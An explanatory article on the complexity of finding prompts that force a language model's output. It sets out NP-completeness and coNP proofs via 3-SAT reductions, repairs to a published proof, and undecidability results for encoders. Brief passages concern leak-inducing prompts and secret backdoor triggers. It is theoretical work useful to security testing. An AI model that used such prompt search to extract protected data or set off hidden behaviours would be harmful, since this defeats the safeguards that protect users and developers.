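# Computational hardness of finding prompts that force a language model's output

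## The search problem and the complexity terms behind it

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. People steer the model with a prompt, the text they give it as input. Often they have an output in mind and need to find a prompt that produces it. A developer may want a prompt that makes the model answer a list of questions correctly, while a security tester may want to know whether any prompt makes it repeat a password from its training data. Computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, can be used to study how many computing steps this search takes.

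Two preprints from September 2026 establish how hard the problem is for general models. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, proved that deciding whether a suitable prompt exists is NP-complete. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, proved that deciding whether some prompt makes a model leak protected text is also NP-complete, and that deciding whether no such prompt exists is coNP-complete. Both results depend on exact definitions, which are easier to follow in a case small enough to work by hand.

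### From tokens to a target probability

A model reads and writes tokens: words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed, finite list, the vocabulary $V$. A prompt is a finite sequence of tokens from $V$. (The "hard" in the title of Yu and colleagues means "made of discrete tokens" and has nothing to do with difficulty. Its opposite is a soft prompt, a set of vectors that an engineer tunes numerically and that need not correspond to any text.)

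Given the text so far, the model computes one score per vocabulary token, the logit $z_t$ of token $t$. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$\pi(t \mid \text{text}) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{u \in V} e^{z_u}}$$

To write more than one token, the program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole output $y = y_1 y_2 \dots y_m$ after a prompt $p$ is therefore a product:

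$$\pi(y \mid p) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} \pi(y_i \mid p\, y_1 \dots y_{i-1})$$

This is the target probability. Yu and colleagues add a query $x$ between the prompt and the output, and they add a factor to the product for the special token that ends the output. They measure success by a loss, $-\ln \pi(y \mid p\,x)$, so a loss of at most $\alpha$ means a target probability of at least $e^{-\alpha}$. If one prompt has to serve several query-answer pairs, they average the losses, so the requirement applies to the geometric mean of the target probabilities.

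### Three tasks and eight prompts

Fix a model, a target output, a length bound $n$ and a probability $\tau$. There are three different things one could want to know.

- The prompt existence problem: does some prompt of at most $n$ tokens give the target a probability of at least $\tau$? The answer is yes or no.
- The prompt search problem: produce such a prompt, or the best one.
- The certification problem: does every prompt in a stated set keep the target probability at or below $\tau$? The answer is again yes or no.

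The toy model has a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B. Let $s$ be the number of places in the text where two neighbouring tokens differ. The model gives A a logit of $s \ln 3$ and B a constant logit of $\ln 3$, so softmax gives A a probability of $3^s/(3^s+3)$, which is 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 9/10 for $s$ = 0, 1, 2 or 3. No real language model works like this, but the example only needs a rule that turns text into logits. The target output is AA, and the prompt must be exactly three tokens long.

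Take the prompt BAB. It has two changes, so the first A gets probability 3/4. The text is now BABA, with three changes, and the second A gets 9/10. The product is 27/40, or 0.675. The full list looks like this:

| Prompt | First A | Second A | Target probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAA | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.0625 |
| AAB | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0.375 |
| ABA | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.5625 |
| ABB | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0.375 |
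| BAA | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| BAB | 3/4 | 9/10 | 0.675 |
| BBA | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| BBB | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.125 |

When $\tau = 0.6$, the answer to the existence problem is yes, BAB solves the search problem, and certification fails. When $\tau = 0.7$, the answer to the existence problem is no, the search problem has no solution, and certification succeeds.

These answers require very different amounts of evidence. One row of the table is enough to prove the yes at 0.6, but proving the guarantee at 0.7 takes all eight, unless there is an argument from the way the model works. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) found the same asymmetry in *What's the Magic Word?*, which studies the reachable set, meaning the outputs that a prompt of limited length can bring about. Each prompt they found proved that one more output belonged to the set, but a failed search didn't prove that an output was outside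 it, so their experiments could bound the set only from below.

Some results replace the probability requirement with greedy decoding, in which the program always picks the most likely token, so the output is certain. In the toy case, greedy decoding produces AA after ABA and BAB. With a single change, A and B tie, and we assume that ties go to B. Yu and colleagues show that the existence problem is NP-complete in this version too.

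### P, NP and coNP

Searching eight prompts is easy. But with a two-token vocabulary there are $2^n$ prompts of length $n$, and at $n = 100$ that is about $10^{30}$, far too many to list. Complexity classes describe how the work grows with the size of the instance, which is one complete set of inputs to the problem.

P is the class of yes/no problems that some algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the size of the instance, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$, even for the worst instance of each size. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, complexity theorists use polynomial time as the standard for feasibility, and problems that require exponential time have traditionally been considered intractable.

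For the toy model, all three tasks are in P, even though there are $2^n$ prompts of length $n$. The model's probability for AA depends only on the number of changes in the prompt and on the prompt's last token, which leaves at most $2n$ cases to compare. The best prompt always alternates and ends in B, so one formula solves all three tasks. A large number of candidates therefore does not by itself make a search hard. But when the instance may contain any model, no known shortcut works for all of them.

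NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every yes has a witness, meaning evidence of polynomial length that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. (The name stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time" and comes from an older definition.) For the prompt existence problem, the witness is the prompt. Checking it means running the model once for each token of the target, multiplying the probabilities and comparing the product with $\tau$. Checking BAB took two runs. Each run takes time polynomial in the number of weights and the length of the text, if the arithmetic uses a limited number of digits.

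The length bound matters because a witness has to be short relative to the instance, and a prompt of unlimited length might not be. Yu and colleagues therefore allow at most $c \cdot \ell^d$ tokens, where $\ell$ is the length of the longest desired answer and $c$ and $d$ are constants. Feng and Stiller get the same effect by writing the length limit in unary, so that a limit of 1,000 tokens adds 1,000 symbols to the instance. In decimal notation, a limit of $10^{100}$ tokens takes only 101 digits, and even the shortest working prompt might be too long to write down or check.

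Every problem in P is also in NP, since an algorithm that solves a problem outright needs no witness. The P versus NP question is whether NP contains any other problems. Goldreich (2008), in *P, NP, and NP-Completeness*, phrases it as whether finding solutions is harder than checking them. Most researchers believe it is, but nobody has proved it.

coNP is the mirror image: the class of yes/no problems in which every *no* has a short, checkable witness. Certification belongs here when decoding is deterministic. To refute the claim that all prompts are safe at 0.6, one shows BAB. To confirm the claim that all prompts are safe at 0.7, one has the whole table, and at length $n$ the table has $2^n$ rows. For special models a short argument can replace it, as the formula does for the toy. For models in general no such argument is on offer: Feng and Stiller show that, unless NP = coNP, no scheme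 of short certificates with a polynomial-time checker can cover every safe instance and reject every unsafe one. The equality of NP and coNP is a second open question, and most researchers expect the answer to be no. (Sampled outputs can push the problem into classes above both.)

### 3-SAT and reductions

The standard example of a problem in NP comes from logic. A formula for 3-SAT has variables that are true or false, grouped into clauses of three. Each clause is an "or" of three variables or negated variables, and an "and" joins the clauses. The question is whether some assignment of true and false makes the whole formula true. Here is a small example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with its three variables renamed $u$, $v$ and $w$. The sign $\lor$ is "or", $\land$ is "and" and $\lnot$ is "not":

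$$(u \lor v \lor w) \land (v \lor \lnot u \lor \lnot w) \land (u \lor \lnot v \lor \lnot w)$$

If A stands for true and B for false, in the order $u$, $v$, $w$, the eight assignments are the same eight strings as the toy prompts. The first clause is false only for BBB, the second only for ABA, and the third only for BAA. The other five strings satisfy the formula, and any one of them is a witness. With three variables the problem is easy, because a formula is unsatisfiable only if it contains all eight possible clauses. With hundreds of variables, each clause still excludes one assignment in eight, but the excluded sets overlap in complicated ways, and no known algorithm always decides in polynomial time whether any assignment remains.

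A reduction from one problem to another is a polynomial-time translation of instances that preserves the yes-or-no answer. If 3-SAT reduces to the prompt existence problem, then a fast algorithm for prompts would also give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, because one could translate the formula into a model, a target and a threshold, and ask whether a suitable prompt exists. For the formula above, the translation could produce a model that gives the target a high probability after the five satisfying strings and a low one after BBB, ABA and BAA. The translation has to build the clauses themselves into the model rather than a list of satisfying strings, since that list may have exponentially many entries and anyone who could write it would already have solved the formula.

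To show that prompt search is hard, one translates a logic problem already known to be hard into prompt search. Translating prompt search into logic would only show that prompt search is no harder than the logic problem.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved in the early 1970s that satisfiability of logical formulas is NP-complete, and Cook's paper also covered 3-SAT. Because reductions can be chained, reducing 3-SAT to a problem is enough to prove that problem NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP. The prompt existence problem is hard in the sense that, if P and NP differ, no polynomial-time algorithm answers it correctly on every instance. Checking every candidate prompt still works, but very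 slowly, and many individual instances may be easy.

### From deciding to finding

All these classes concern yes/no questions, whereas an attacker or an engineer wants the prompt itself. The gap is smaller than it looks.

A procedure that decides the existence problem for prompts with a fixed beginning can also be used to find a prompt that reaches $\tau$, one token at a time. In the toy case with $\tau$ = 0.6, the procedure first confirms that some prompt works. No prompt starting with A does, since the best of those, ABA, reaches only 0.5625, so the first token must be B. Some prompt starting with BA works, but BAA does not, which leaves BAB. In general, the search tries each token of the vocabulary in the first position until the procedure returns yes, keeps that token and moves to the next position, so finding a prompt of length $n$ takes at most $n \cdot |V|$ calls. With 50,000 tokens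 and a prompt of length 20, that is at most a million calls, compared with roughly $10^{94}$ candidate prompts. *Decision, search, and optimization problems; self reducibility* (Hadzilacos, 2025) gives the same construction for logical formulas, fixing the truth value of one variable at a time, and notes that every NP-complete problem allows some version of it.

In the setting of Yu and colleagues, the procedure does not even need to accept a fixed beginning. The query comes directly after the prompt, so one can build the prompt backwards from its last token. To test a candidate for that token, one adds it to the front of the query, lowers the length bound by one, and asks the ordinary existence question for the same model.

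Finding the best prompt takes only a little more computation. If the answers to the existence question are yes at $\tau$ = 0.5, no at 0.75, yes at 0.625 and no at 0.6875, the toy's highest target probability must lie between 0.625 and 0.6875. Each further question halves the interval. The search then builds the prompt at the highest threshold that got a yes. So, at least for deterministic models, either all three tasks can be solved efficiently or none can. A fast and fully general way to decide existence would also find prompts, and its "no" answers would certify that none exist. *The P vs. NP Problem* (Vadhan, 2021) states the general theorem that P equals NP exactly when every search problem with efficiently checkable solutions is efficiently solvable.

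Searchers can know that a prompt exists but be unable to find it only if they learned of its existence from another source and lack an efficient procedure for the existence question in general. Factoring whole numbers is a familiar parallel. A fast test determines whether a number is composite, and so whether it has factors other than 1 and itself, but nobody has published a fast method for finding the factors of large numbers on an ordinary computer. This is consistent with the token-by-token argument, because the compositeness test answers only one question about each number. A procedure that could also determine whether the number has such a factor below any given limit could quickly find one by narrowing the limit. With prompts, a developer might train a secret trigger phrase into the model and disclose that it exists without revealing it. Everyone else then has the answer to one existence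 question, but the token-by-token method needs the answers to up to $n \cdot |V|$ of them.

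## How a logic formula becomes a prompt-search problem

To turn 3-SAT into prompt search, one has to write the clauses of a formula into the weights of a language model. For the three-clause formula from the last section, the whole model fits on half a page. Here is the formula again:

$$(u \lor v \lor w) \land (v \lor \lnot u \lor \lnot w) \land (u \lor \lnot v \lor \lnot w)$$

A still stands for true and B for false, and the vocabulary contains only these two tokens. The prompt has three tokens, one each for $u$, $v$ and $w$, and the target output is the single token A.

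The model is a small transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. An attention layer then gives each position a weighted average of the vectors at its own position and at earlier ones. A feed-forward layer works on each position separately. Its units each compute a weighted sum and apply ReLU, which replaces a negative result with zero, so ReLU(−2) = 0 and ReLU(1) = 1. The vector at the last position determines the logits.

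### One unit per clause

Let $N$ be the number of variables and $M$ the number of clauses. The embedding writes the truth value at position $i$ into coordinate $i$ and leaves all other coordinates at zero. For example, when $N = 3$, the prompt AAB becomes the three vectors (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,0).

The attention layer gives all positions equal weight, so the last position receives the average, (1/3, 1/3, 0). Multiplying by $N$ gives (1,1,0), the whole assignment in one place. (Ordinary transformers add a token vector to a position vector, which does not directly give this embedding, but one extra layer of ReLU units can produce it.)

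Each clause then gets one ReLU unit, which applies ReLU to 1 minus the number of true literals in the clause, where a literal is a variable or its negation. If all three literals are false, the unit outputs 1. Otherwise, the value inside the ReLU is zero or negative, and the unit outputs 0. For the clause $v \lor \lnot u \lor \lnot w$, the number of true literals is $v + (1-u) + (1-w)$, so the unit computes $\text{ReLU}(u + w - v - 1)$.

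The logit of B is always 0, and the logit of A is

$$K\,(1 - 2 \times \text{number of violated clauses})$$

where $K$ is a positive constant of our choice. This is how it works out for a prompt that satisfies the formula and one that fails:

| | Computation | AAB | ABA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $u \lor v \lor w$ | $\text{ReLU}(1-u-v-w)$ | 0 | 0 |
| $v \lor \lnot u \lor \lnot w$ | $\text{ReLU}(u+w-v-1)$ | 0 | 1 |
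| $u \lor \lnot v \lor \lnot w$ | $\text{ReLU}(v+w-u-1)$ | 0 | 0 |
| Logit of A | $K(1-2 \times \text{sum})$ | $K$ | $-K$ |

With $K = \ln 9$, softmax gives A a probability of 9/10 after each of the five satisfying prompts, including AAB, and 1/10 after ABA, BBB and BAA.

The same recipe works for any 3-SAT formula. A prompt that satisfies every clause gives A the logit $K$, and a prompt that violates at least one gives it at most $-K$. So some prompt gives A a probability of at least 1/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Building the model takes one pass through the clauses. That is a complete reduction from 3-SAT to the prompt existence problem. (Allowing shorter prompts would not change the answer. The missing variables then count as false, and any clause that this assignment violates still pushes its unit to at least 1.)

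### Where the difficulty sits

This model has a two-token vocabulary, one attention layer that only takes an average, and a one-token target. It doesn't need high-precision arithmetic, because the logits of A and B always differ by at least $K$. The search is therefore hard even without a large vocabulary, more complex attention, a long target, or high precision.

The difficulty comes from clauses that share variables. Changing one token to satisfy a clause can leave another clause with the same variable unsatisfied. If the logit of A were a weighted sum of the truth values, without the ReLU units, a searcher could choose the better token at each position separately and finish in $N$ choices.

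The reduction encodes the formula in the model's weights, so each new formula needs a new model. It therefore proves hardness for the model-as-input problem, where the weights are part of the instance, but not for a fixed model where only the target changes.

The hardness also depends on tokens being discrete. A soft prompt can use, at every position, the vector halfway between the embeddings of A and B. Every variable then has the value 1/2, and every clause has 3/2 true literals, so all the units output 0 and A gets the logit $K$ whether or not the formula is satisfiable. Finding a soft prompt for this model is trivial, even though finding a hard prompt is as difficult as 3-SAT.

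Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, closes the loophole with a ReLU network that counts the satisfied clauses of a 3-SAT formula and accepts arbitrary real numbers as inputs. The network has two hidden layers and, for $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, needs $4n + 2m + 1$ units beyond the inputs. It stretches and clips each input so that 1/2 counts as neither true nor false. No real-valued input then scores higher than the true-false assignment it rounds to, so the network reaches the value $m$ only if the formula is satisfiable. Allowing continuous inputs therefore does not make this kind of search easy in general.

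### The construction of Yu and colleagues

Yu and colleagues prove their Theorem 4.2 by the same kind of reduction, but their definition of a transformer rules out the embedding above. A token's embedding depends only on the token, and positions are used only in computing the attention scores, so there is no direct way to write "the token at position 7 is true" into coordinate 7. Instead, they count a variable as true if its token makes up a large enough share of the text.

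The vocabulary has one token for each of the formula's $N$ variables, one for each of its $M$ clauses, and one that ends the output. The clause tokens serve as place markers. The query is the marker for clause 1, and the desired answer is the markers for clauses 2 to $M$ in order, followed by the end token. Producing this answer takes $M$ steps, and at each step the logit of the correct next token depends on one clause. The logit is large if that clause has a true literal. Otherwise it is at most 0, which is also the logit of every variable token, so it is not the unique maximum.

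For the small formula, call the variable tokens U, V and W and the markers 1, 2 and 3. The query is 1 and the answer is 2, 3, end. To express "$u$ and $v$ true, $w$ false", the prompt repeats each true variable's token $3M$ times, so here it is nine U's followed by nine V's. With the query appended, the text has 19 tokens. U has a share of 9/19, about 0.47, and W has a share of 0. The model treats a share above $1/N$ as true and a share below $1/(N+M+2)$ as false, in this case 1/3 and 1/8. (The proof assumes at least six variables and six clauses. The small case only illustrates the encoding.)

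The embedding has $4(N+M)$ dimensions, four for each token. The attention layer fills all four with the token's share of the text, and the feed-forward layer converts three of these copies into other quantities. One rises steeply once the share exceeds $1/N$, and the difference between the other two is nonzero only when the share is below $1/(N+M+2)$. For each clause, the output layer adds up the appropriate quantities for the three literals and subtracts a penalty of $100M^2$ times the share of every marker except the clause's own. The marker at the end of the text has an extra 1 added to its share because the attention layer adds its input to its output. This distinguishes the clauses because, when marker 4 is the latest token, the extra 1 increases the penalty for every clause except clause 4.

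Yu and colleagues set the loss limit to $\ln 2$, so the whole answer must have a probability of at least 1/2. Each correct token must then be the most likely one at its step. If some other token were at least as likely, the correct one would have a probability of at most 1/2, and multiplying by the probabilities of the remaining answer tokens would bring the product below 1/2. Conversely, a prompt that encodes a satisfying assignment makes each correct token close enough to certain that the total loss stays within $\ln 2$.

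This encoding cannot express two assignments. If every variable is true, each of the $N$ tokens would need a share above $1/N$, which is impossible. If every variable is false, the prompt has no tokens. The reduction therefore tries these two assignments on the formula directly, which is quick, and uses the prompt question for the rest.

### Repairs to the printed proof

Three steps in the proof do not work as printed, though all three have simple repairs.

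One of them concerns the attention layer. Attention weights depend on scores, which in turn depend on the product of the query and key matrices. Yu and colleagues set this product to the identity matrix, which gives two positions a score of 4 if they have the same token and 0 if they don't. The last position would then weight itself $e^4$, or about 55, times as heavily as a position with a different token. But the next line of the proof uses a plain average over all positions. Setting the product to zero would make all scores equal and give exactly that average, which is all the rest of the proof needs.

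The penalty causes the other two problems. By the time the model reaches a late clause, the text contains the markers of the earlier clauses, and the penalty includes them. The proof treats their contribution as zero. With ten variables, ten clauses and five true variables, the prompt has 150 tokens. By the last clause the text has 160, nine of which are earlier markers. The penalty is then $100 \times 10^2 \times 9/160$, or about 560, whereas a clause whose only true literal is a negated variable scores less than 21. The correct token therefore loses even though the assignment satisfies the formula. Using longer blocks of each variable token makes the markers' share of the text as small as necessary.

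The penalty can also be too weak when very few variables are true. Each true variable then has a large share, which the steep function turns into a very large score. For 60 variables, 60 clauses and a single true variable, a clause containing that variable can score about 1.27 million, while the penalty is about 0.36 million. That clause's token then beats the correct one at a step that belongs to another clause. A larger penalty constant prevents this.

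Theorem 4.2 still holds if the penalty constant is set to $20MN^2$ and each block is $200MN^2$ tokens long. The scores of all wrong tokens then stay at or below 0, while the earlier markers lower the correct token's score, otherwise at least $1.4M$, by at most $0.1M$, so it still scores highest. The prompt remains polynomial in length, and the reduction can choose large enough constants $c$ and $d$ for the length bound because they are part of the instance. The half of the proof that goes from a working prompt to a satisfying assignment is unaffected, because it uses only the fact that the penalty is never negative.

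### One pair, best prompts and greedy decoding

The reduction uses one query and one answer. Yu and colleagues state in Corollary 4.3 that the existence problem is NP-complete even for a task with a single query-answer pair, so the hardness doesn't depend on making one prompt work for many queries.

Finding the prompt with the lowest loss is NP-hard (Corollary 4.5), because anyone who had that prompt could answer the existence question by running the model on it, computing the loss and comparing it with $\ln 2$.

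Proposition 4.6, the result for greedy decoding, uses the same construction. Its proof is shorter because it only needs to check whether the correct token has the highest logit at each step, without calculating the loss. The same result follows directly in the clean model, because A has a higher logit than B exactly when the prompt satisfies every clause. Yu and colleagues also show that, with several pairs, finding the prompt that gets the most answers exactly right is NP-hard.

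### Settling for a rough approximation

An engineer might be content with a prompt that is reasonably close to the best one. The proof of Theorem 4.2 does not rule out a fast method for finding such a prompt, because it only separates losses of at most $\ln 2$ from losses above $\ln 2$, and the two could be very close together. On the clean model, however, choosing a larger $K$ gives a much stronger result.

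If the formula is satisfiable, the best target probability is $1/(1+e^{-K})$. If not, no prompt gets above $1/(1+e^{K})$. The ratio between the two is

$$\frac{1/(1+e^{-K})}{1/(1+e^{K})} = e^{K}$$

With $K = 7$, the best prompt gives the target a probability of either more than 99.9% or less than 0.1%, and deciding which case holds is as hard as 3-SAT.

A polynomial-time method that always found a prompt whose target probability is within a factor of 1,000 of the best would solve 3-SAT. The factor $e^7$ is about 1,097, so on a satisfiable formula the method would have to return a prompt with a probability above $1/(1+e^7)$, and only satisfying assignments have a probability that high. With $K = N$ the factor grows to $e^N$, and $K$ still takes only a few digits to write down. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a target probability within even an exponentially large factor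 of the best on every instance.

The inapproximability requires a logit steep enough to move the probability of A from nearly 0 to nearly 1. In the clean model, a prompt that violates even one clause out of a thousand scores $-K$, on the wrong side of the gap. Suppose instead that the logit of A were the fraction of satisfied clauses. Finding the best prompt would remain NP-hard, because that prompt would still show whether all the clauses can be satisfied together. But every prompt would give A a probability between 0.5 and 0.73, so any prompt would be within a factor of 1.5 of the best.

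### The limits that Yu and colleagues state

In an appendix on scope, Yu and colleagues write that their proof applies to any class of models that contains the transformers they construct. It also applies to a class that contains only imitations of those transformers, if the imitations match them where the proof needs them to and are at most polynomially larger. They consider this condition mild because the construction needs only one working attention layer with a simple structure.

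How mild this condition is depends on where the imitation must match the original. It must match closely enough on every prompt up to the length bound, although the phrase "on the constructed point" could suggest only the intended prompts, which are blocks of repeated tokens. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no prompt within the bound may produce the target output. If the imitation produced it after even one gibberish prompt, the formula would be wrongly reported as satisfiable. Matching the original on all these prompts is much harder than matching it on a few test inputs.

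The other limit is that, as Yu and colleagues say, their optimisation results strictly apply only to methods that find the global optimum, the best prompt of all. Most gradient-based methods in practice stop at a local optimum, a prompt that no small change improves, and Yu and colleagues do not extend their conclusions to these. Such methods can be fast because they don't guarantee the best prompt. In the clean model, a search that changes one token at a time may stop at a prompt that violates a single clause, if every change would violate at least one other. The target probability there is at most $1/(1+e^K)$ even if a satisfying prompt exists elsewhere, so the user has a local optimum but no working prompt. Theorem 4.2 applies again if the user needs a guarantee of finding a prompt that reaches a stated target probability whenever one exists.

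### Whether the result is the first of its kind

Yu and colleagues write that their theorem is, as far as they know, the first result on the computational complexity of hard prompting. Several earlier results come close, and the paper's related-work section mentions none of the 2024 ones described below.

The technique is older. Wurm credits the first complexity results on reachability in ReLU networks to Katz and colleagues (2017) and to Sälzer and Lange. Reachability is the question of whether some permitted input leads to some specified output. Those networks take real numbers as inputs, and the papers are about verifying neural networks in general, so a reader interested in prompts could easily miss them.

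Two papers from 2024 prove hardness results for language models, but for searches over something other than the prompt. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies the different ways to split a given text into tokens. The Llama 2 tokenizer splits "Tokens" into "Tok" and "ens", but "Tok", "en" and "s" spell the same word. The paper proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether any tokenization of a given text has a probability above a given threshold. The proof also starts from 3-SAT, and it encodes each variable's truth value as a choice between tokenizations of a piece of the text. As in prompt search, the searcher chooses a token sequence to raise a probability that the model assigns, but here all candidates have to spell the same string.

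*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) shows that searching for a response can also be hard. With the prompt fixed, finding the model's most likely response of a given length is NP-hard, even for a simple type of model with a vocabulary of two tokens, although sampling a response and calculating the probability of a given response are both fast. The proof uses max-cut, the problem of dividing the nodes of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them.

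The closest predecessors search over inputs to a transformer. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a transformer encoder, which classifies a text instead of continuing it, accepts at least one input up to a length bound written in unary. This is nearly the prompt existence problem for a one-token target. Both kinds of model compute their result from the vector at the last position, and in the clean construction one could relabel the output A as "accept" without changing anything else. Translating between the two problems is not automatic in general, because their definitions of a transformer differ. Every position in the encoders attends to the whole text, and the encoders used in the hardness proof put all attention on the highest-scoring positions, whereas Yu and colleagues use softmax.

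Feng and Stiller point to another precedent, a 2024 paper by Draguns and colleagues on backdoors in transformers, which are hidden behaviours that a secret input sets off. The paper includes an NP-complete problem about finding such an input. Feng and Stiller's theorem on leaking prompts appeared in the same month as Yu and colleagues' theorem.

So the claim to be first holds only if the problem is defined narrowly as finding a prompt for a text-generating transformer, with the prompt judged by the model's loss on query-answer pairs. Finding an input that makes a transformer give a chosen result was proved NP-complete in 2024 or earlier.

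## How prompt length and number precision change the difficulty

Sälzer and colleagues proved that, for transformer encoders, deciding whether any input produces the required output is NP-complete when the limit on input length is written in unary. The same theorem also covers limits written in binary. The paper's four other theorems set no length limit, and most of them restrict how many digits the model calculates with. Depending on these choices, the problem ranges from NP-complete to unsolvable by any algorithm.

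### The same question with a yes/no output

The satisfiability problem is to decide whether a given encoder accepts at least one text, meaning that it computes the number 1 from that text. Sälzer and colleagues note that their results stay the same if acceptance means reaching a threshold $c$ instead. If the number is the target's probability and the threshold is $\tau$, this is the prompt existence problem for a one-token target.

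They chose this problem because checking most guarantees one might want involves solving it. Suppose a developer wants to verify that a model accepts only texts in which every key has a matching value after it. The guarantee fails exactly when the model accepts a text that breaks this rule, so checking the guarantee means solving a satisfiability problem.

For a decoder, the kind of transformer that writes text, the problem is close to the encoder version if the target must come directly after the prompt. It becomes much harder if the model may write any amount of other text first. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) concludes that decoders with unlimited intermediate steps can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Softmax encoders, by contrast, probably cannot even evaluate nested true/false formulas. *Softmax Transformers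 are Turing-Complete* (2025) extends the decoder result to softmax attention, with attention scores multiplied by $\log n$ for a text of $n$ tokens so that a position can still single out one other position in a very long text.

For decoders like these, the problem is unsolvable even when the prompt is fixed. Deciding whether the target ever appears amounts to deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can always do that. This is why Sälzer and colleagues study only encoders.

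### Prompts of any length

Their Theorem 1 covers encoders with hard attention, which gives all weight to the highest-scoring positions and splits it equally between ties. Without a length limit, satisfiability for these encoders is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every encoder, however long it runs. Trying all texts in order of length will eventually find one that the encoder accepts, if one exists. Otherwise the search runs forever, and there is no general way to tell when to stop.

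The proof uses a tiling puzzle with a finite set of tile types and rules for which types may go to the right of each type and which may go below it. The board is a triangle with one cell in the top row, two in the next, and so on. A given start tile goes at the top and a given final tile at the end of the last row. The problem is to decide whether a triangle of some size can be filled this way.

A completed board can record a run of a Turing machine, with one row for each step. After $i$ steps, a machine that starts at the left end of an empty tape can have changed at most $i$ cells, so a triangular board is large enough. The horizontal rules keep each row consistent, and the vertical rules make each row follow from the one above by one step of the machine. The final tile marks the point where the machine stops, so a solution exists exactly when the machine stops.

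To turn the puzzle into a prompt, Sälzer and colleagues list the tiles row by row, with one token per tile. With positions numbered from 0, the first five rows look like this:

| Row | Positions |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 3 | 6, 7, 8, 9 |
| 4 | 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 |

The encoder has to compare each tile with its neighbours. The right-hand neighbour is the next token, but the distance to the tile below depends on the row. For example, position 7 is below position 4, and position 11 is below position 7. In general, the tile below position $i$ in row $r$ is at position $i + r + 1$.

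Rows start at the triangular numbers 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, so the encoder can find a position's row by counting the triangular numbers up to that position. The position encoding, the part of the input vector that depends on position, contains both $i$ and the $i$-th triangular number. For example, position 7 attends equally to all positions whose triangular number is at most 7, which are positions 0 to 3. A special coordinate is 1 at position 0 and 0 elsewhere, so its average over these four positions is 1/4. This shows that four rows have begun, which puts position 7 in row 3. The next layer looks up the start of row 3, which is 6, and subtracts it from 7 to get column 1.

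A third layer then retrieves the neighbouring tiles. To retrieve the vector at position $f$, the attention head gives each position $j$ a score of $-|f-j|$, which is highest at $j = f$. This requires a more flexible scoring function than usual, one that passes the product of the query and key vectors through a small ReLU network. Further ReLU units output 0 for each permitted pair of tiles and a positive number for each forbidden pair. The last layer averages these outputs over the text, and the encoder outputs 1 only if the average is 0.

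The model checks a proposed solution by looking for violations, as in the 3-SAT reduction. The 3-SAT model needs one unit per clause, but this encoder stays the same size no matter how many tiles the text contains. A four-layer model can therefore check a program run of any length.

The undecidability result does not depend on infinitely precise numbers. By Theorem 2, the problem is still undecidable with logarithmic precision, where the number of bits per value can grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the text length. The numbers in the construction grow polynomially with the text length. For a text of a million tokens, the largest triangular number is about $5 \times 10^{11}$, which takes 39 bits.

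### Length limits in unary and in binary

A length limit makes the problem decidable for every encoder whose output a computer can calculate, because it leaves only finitely many texts to try. Sälzer and colleagues prove in Theorem 3 that the problem's difficulty then depends on how the instance states the limit.

A limit of one million tokens takes a million symbols to write in unary but only 20 digits in binary, and 40 binary digits allow about a trillion tokens. With a unary limit, a working prompt's length is polynomial in the size of the instance, so the prompt is a short witness, and the problem is NP-complete. The shortest working prompt may be exponentially longer than the instance if the limit is written in binary.

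The binary version is NEXPTIME-complete. NEXPTIME is the class of yes/no problems in which every yes has a witness of at most exponential length that an algorithm can check in exponential time. Because NEXPTIME is known to contain problems outside NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the binary version. NP-hardness would rule out such an algorithm only under the unproved assumption that P ≠ NP.

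The notation doesn't affect how long a particular search takes. Trying all prompts of up to a million tokens takes the same number of steps whether the limit is written in binary, with 20 symbols, or in unary, with a million. The notation only changes the input length against which those steps are measured. Unary is the more sensible choice for prompts that somebody has to write out and feed into a model.

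### Numbers of fixed width

Computers store each number in a model with a fixed number of bits, and 16 bits allow at most 65,536 different values. Sälzer and colleagues show that this restriction makes satisfiability decidable even without a length limit.

Theorem 4 covers encoders with softmax or hard attention in which all calculations use $b$ bits and the position encoding repeats every $p$ positions. If such an encoder accepts any text, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the encoder's size, which includes the vocabulary, layers, heads, vector dimension, $p$ and $b$. Any longer text contains a stretch that can be cut without changing the output. If the length of the stretch is a multiple of $p$, the remaining tokens keep their position vectors, and $b$-bit numbers have too few possible values for the attention results to reflect the missing tokens. For example, an 8-bit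 counter that stops at 255 has the same value after 300 repetitions of a token as after 3,000. A search can therefore stop at an exponential length, which puts the problem in NEXPTIME.

This is only an upper bound, and the problem may be easier. To prove a matching lower bound, one would translate tiling puzzles with a binary size limit into encoders that reject boards of the wrong size. A board with $2^{20}$ rows has about $5.5 \times 10^{11}$ tiles. The position encoding would apparently need a period at least that long to recognise the length, and because the period counts towards the encoder's size, the translation would take exponential time.

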